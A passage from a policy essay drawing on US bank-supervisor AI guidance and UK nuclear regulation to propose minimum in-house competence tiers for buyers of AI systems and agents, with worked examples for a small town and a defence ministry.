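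The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore leaves out the models that banks probably understand least, though banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote as leaving such tools under the general rules on risk management, not as an exemption. The OCC announced at the same time that the agencies would ask for comments on how banks use AI.

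By June, without waiting for a new text, examiners were asking banks about their AI vendors, the vendors' subcontractors, "kill switches" and plans for failures, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October they asked whether banks could limit, audit and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

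On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework covers generative AI and agents, but it creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to judge a system mainly by what happens if it fails, whether the bank could undo the damage, and how much the system does on its own, and less by how advanced the technology is. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

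The OCC's framework sorts AI uses into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the lowest covers tools under human control with no exposure of customer or financial data. The highest covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. For the riskier uses, examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC also recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes with updates, prompts or a vendor's modifications. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that ordinary vendor checks may miss an agent the vendor runs or an AI feature it adds later.

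American banks can therefore delegate more than British nuclear operators can, and more than they could under SR 11-7. But an examiner can still ask a bank how it would stop an AI agent, and saying that the vendor handles it would be a poor answer.

### A minimum for buyers of frontier AI

Neither ONR nor the bank supervisors have set a minimum competence for buyers of frontier AI, but one can derive a minimum from their rules. The OCC's criteria give the levels of risk, and ONR's definition gives the tasks a buyer has to keep in-house.

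A buyer should keep in-house the knowledge that nobody else has, such as what its work requires and which errors it can tolerate. It should also make the decisions in which a vendor has a stake, such as whether to accept the system and when to stop it. Buyers can share work that would be the same for all of them, such as attacking a widely used agent to find its weaknesses. A buyer can hire a contractor for any work whose result can be checked by its own staff or by someone independent of the contractor.

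| Risk | Typical use | What the buyer must know in-house | What it can share | What it can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts and summaries for staff, with no sensitive data | Which tools staff use, what they may enter, and how to do the task unaided | Lists of approved products; model rules for staff | The whole system |
| Moderate | Drafts or advice about individual people, with a person deciding each case | What a good answer is; how to mark a sample; who can stop the system | Test cases, a statistician, security checks, contract terms | Set-up, document search, routine monitoring |
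| High | Agents that change records, pay money or send letters without review, where the buyer can undo mistakes | All of the above, plus two people who can read logs, limit permissions, stop the agent and restore the data | Attack testing; reports of failures at other buyers | Engineering and daily operation, under the buyer's supervision |
| Critical | Uses where a failure could kill or do other harm that nobody can undo | All of the above, plus its own evaluators, and staff who can run or replace the system without the vendor | Research and testing with allied governments and public institutes | The model, computing power and specialist help, but never the decision to accept the system |

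The third level requires two people because of ONR's concern about skills that only one person has. Someone else might reasonably require three, or put a use at a different level. The derivation also depends on lessons from reactors and bank models carrying over to frontier AI, which is less well understood, and that is a reason to treat the table as a lower limit.

### A small town and a defence ministry

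A town of 8,000 people might have a clerk, a planning officer and one IT technician. If its staff use a chat subscription to tidy up the minutes of public meetings, the risk is low. The clerk needs to know who uses it and to stop them from pasting in residents' files.

The town also wants the model to draft answers to questions about building permits. The planning officer checks every draft anyway, and can mark 50 of them carefully each month in about four hours. If none of the 50 has a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6 percent. After a year, if all 600 marked drafts are free of serious errors, that upper limit falls to 0.5 percent. That is probably good enough for drafts that an expert reads before they go out.

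Then a vendor offers an agent that issues parking permits and refunds without anyone checking. The risk is high but not critical, because the town can undo a wrong refund. However, only one person in the town could control the agent's permissions and restore the data, and nobody could cover for that person during a holiday. The town should turn the agent down or run it jointly with the county. A county engineer who knows the town's systems and works under its direction could be the second person, by analogy with the contractors ONR allows.

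A defence ministry has uses for AI at every level. It can treat a tool for drafting routine letters much as the town does. For a system that helps choose targets, it needs its own evaluators, because the most relevant test data are secret and nobody else can decide how many errors are acceptable in a strike. It also needs officers who can still choose targets without the system, and engineers who can install a new version, compare it with the old one and restore the old one if necessary.

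The ministry can easily afford its own evaluators. Forty of them at $500,000 a year each would cost $20 million, a tenth of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's four AI awards of July 2025. Pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the budget, but people aren't attracted only by money. The US government's Tech Force, which brings technical staff into agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. If the ministry hires people for such short terms, it also needs permanent staff who can learn from them before they leave.

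Even an excellent team could not rule out a hidden fault in a new model, so the ministry cannot buy that assurance from an outside expert. The ministry has to limit what the system can do on its own, and where that isn't possible, it should not use the system.

### Can small buyers afford it?

One objection is that even a modest minimum is too much for small buyers. Suppose the town sends 1,000 letters a year and the model saves five minutes on each. That saves about 83 hours a year, so a test that takes 250 hours of marking would use up three years of savings. The benefits office, with 50,000 letters, saves about 4,200 hours a year and would make up the 250 hours in about three weeks. A strict rule could therefore leave small towns without useful tools. Their residents would wait longer for answers and still be harmed by the mistakes people make without those tools.

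Supervisors have partly accepted this argument for banks. The OCC has told community banks that they don't have to validate their models every year if their approach suits their risks (FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*). Under the November framework, examiners are to consider a community bank's size and complexity as well as its use of AI (Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ONR scales its expectations to the danger of the work.

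ONR's approach is fairer to the people at risk. Supervisors can reasonably worry less about small banks, because a small bank's failure does less damage to the economy. But a family wrongly refused housing support by a small town is harmed as much as one refused by a large city. A small buyer should be held to a lower standard only if it chooses less risky uses.

Buyers can avoid much of the work by sharing it. If 40 towns with similar rules split the 250 hours of marking, each does a little over six. They would have to use the same model, instructions and document search, and each would still need to check a few of its own letters. They could also share a list of questions for vendors. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports a similar effort in banking, where the umbrella group of state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, has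 published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A small bank can read the same questions before it buys.

The objection is strongest for agents. Forty towns can share a test, but each town still needs someone who can stop its own agent when it starts refunding the wrong people, and many small towns will struggle to find two people who can do this. These towns can still use a model that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, which saves less time but needs far less expertise.
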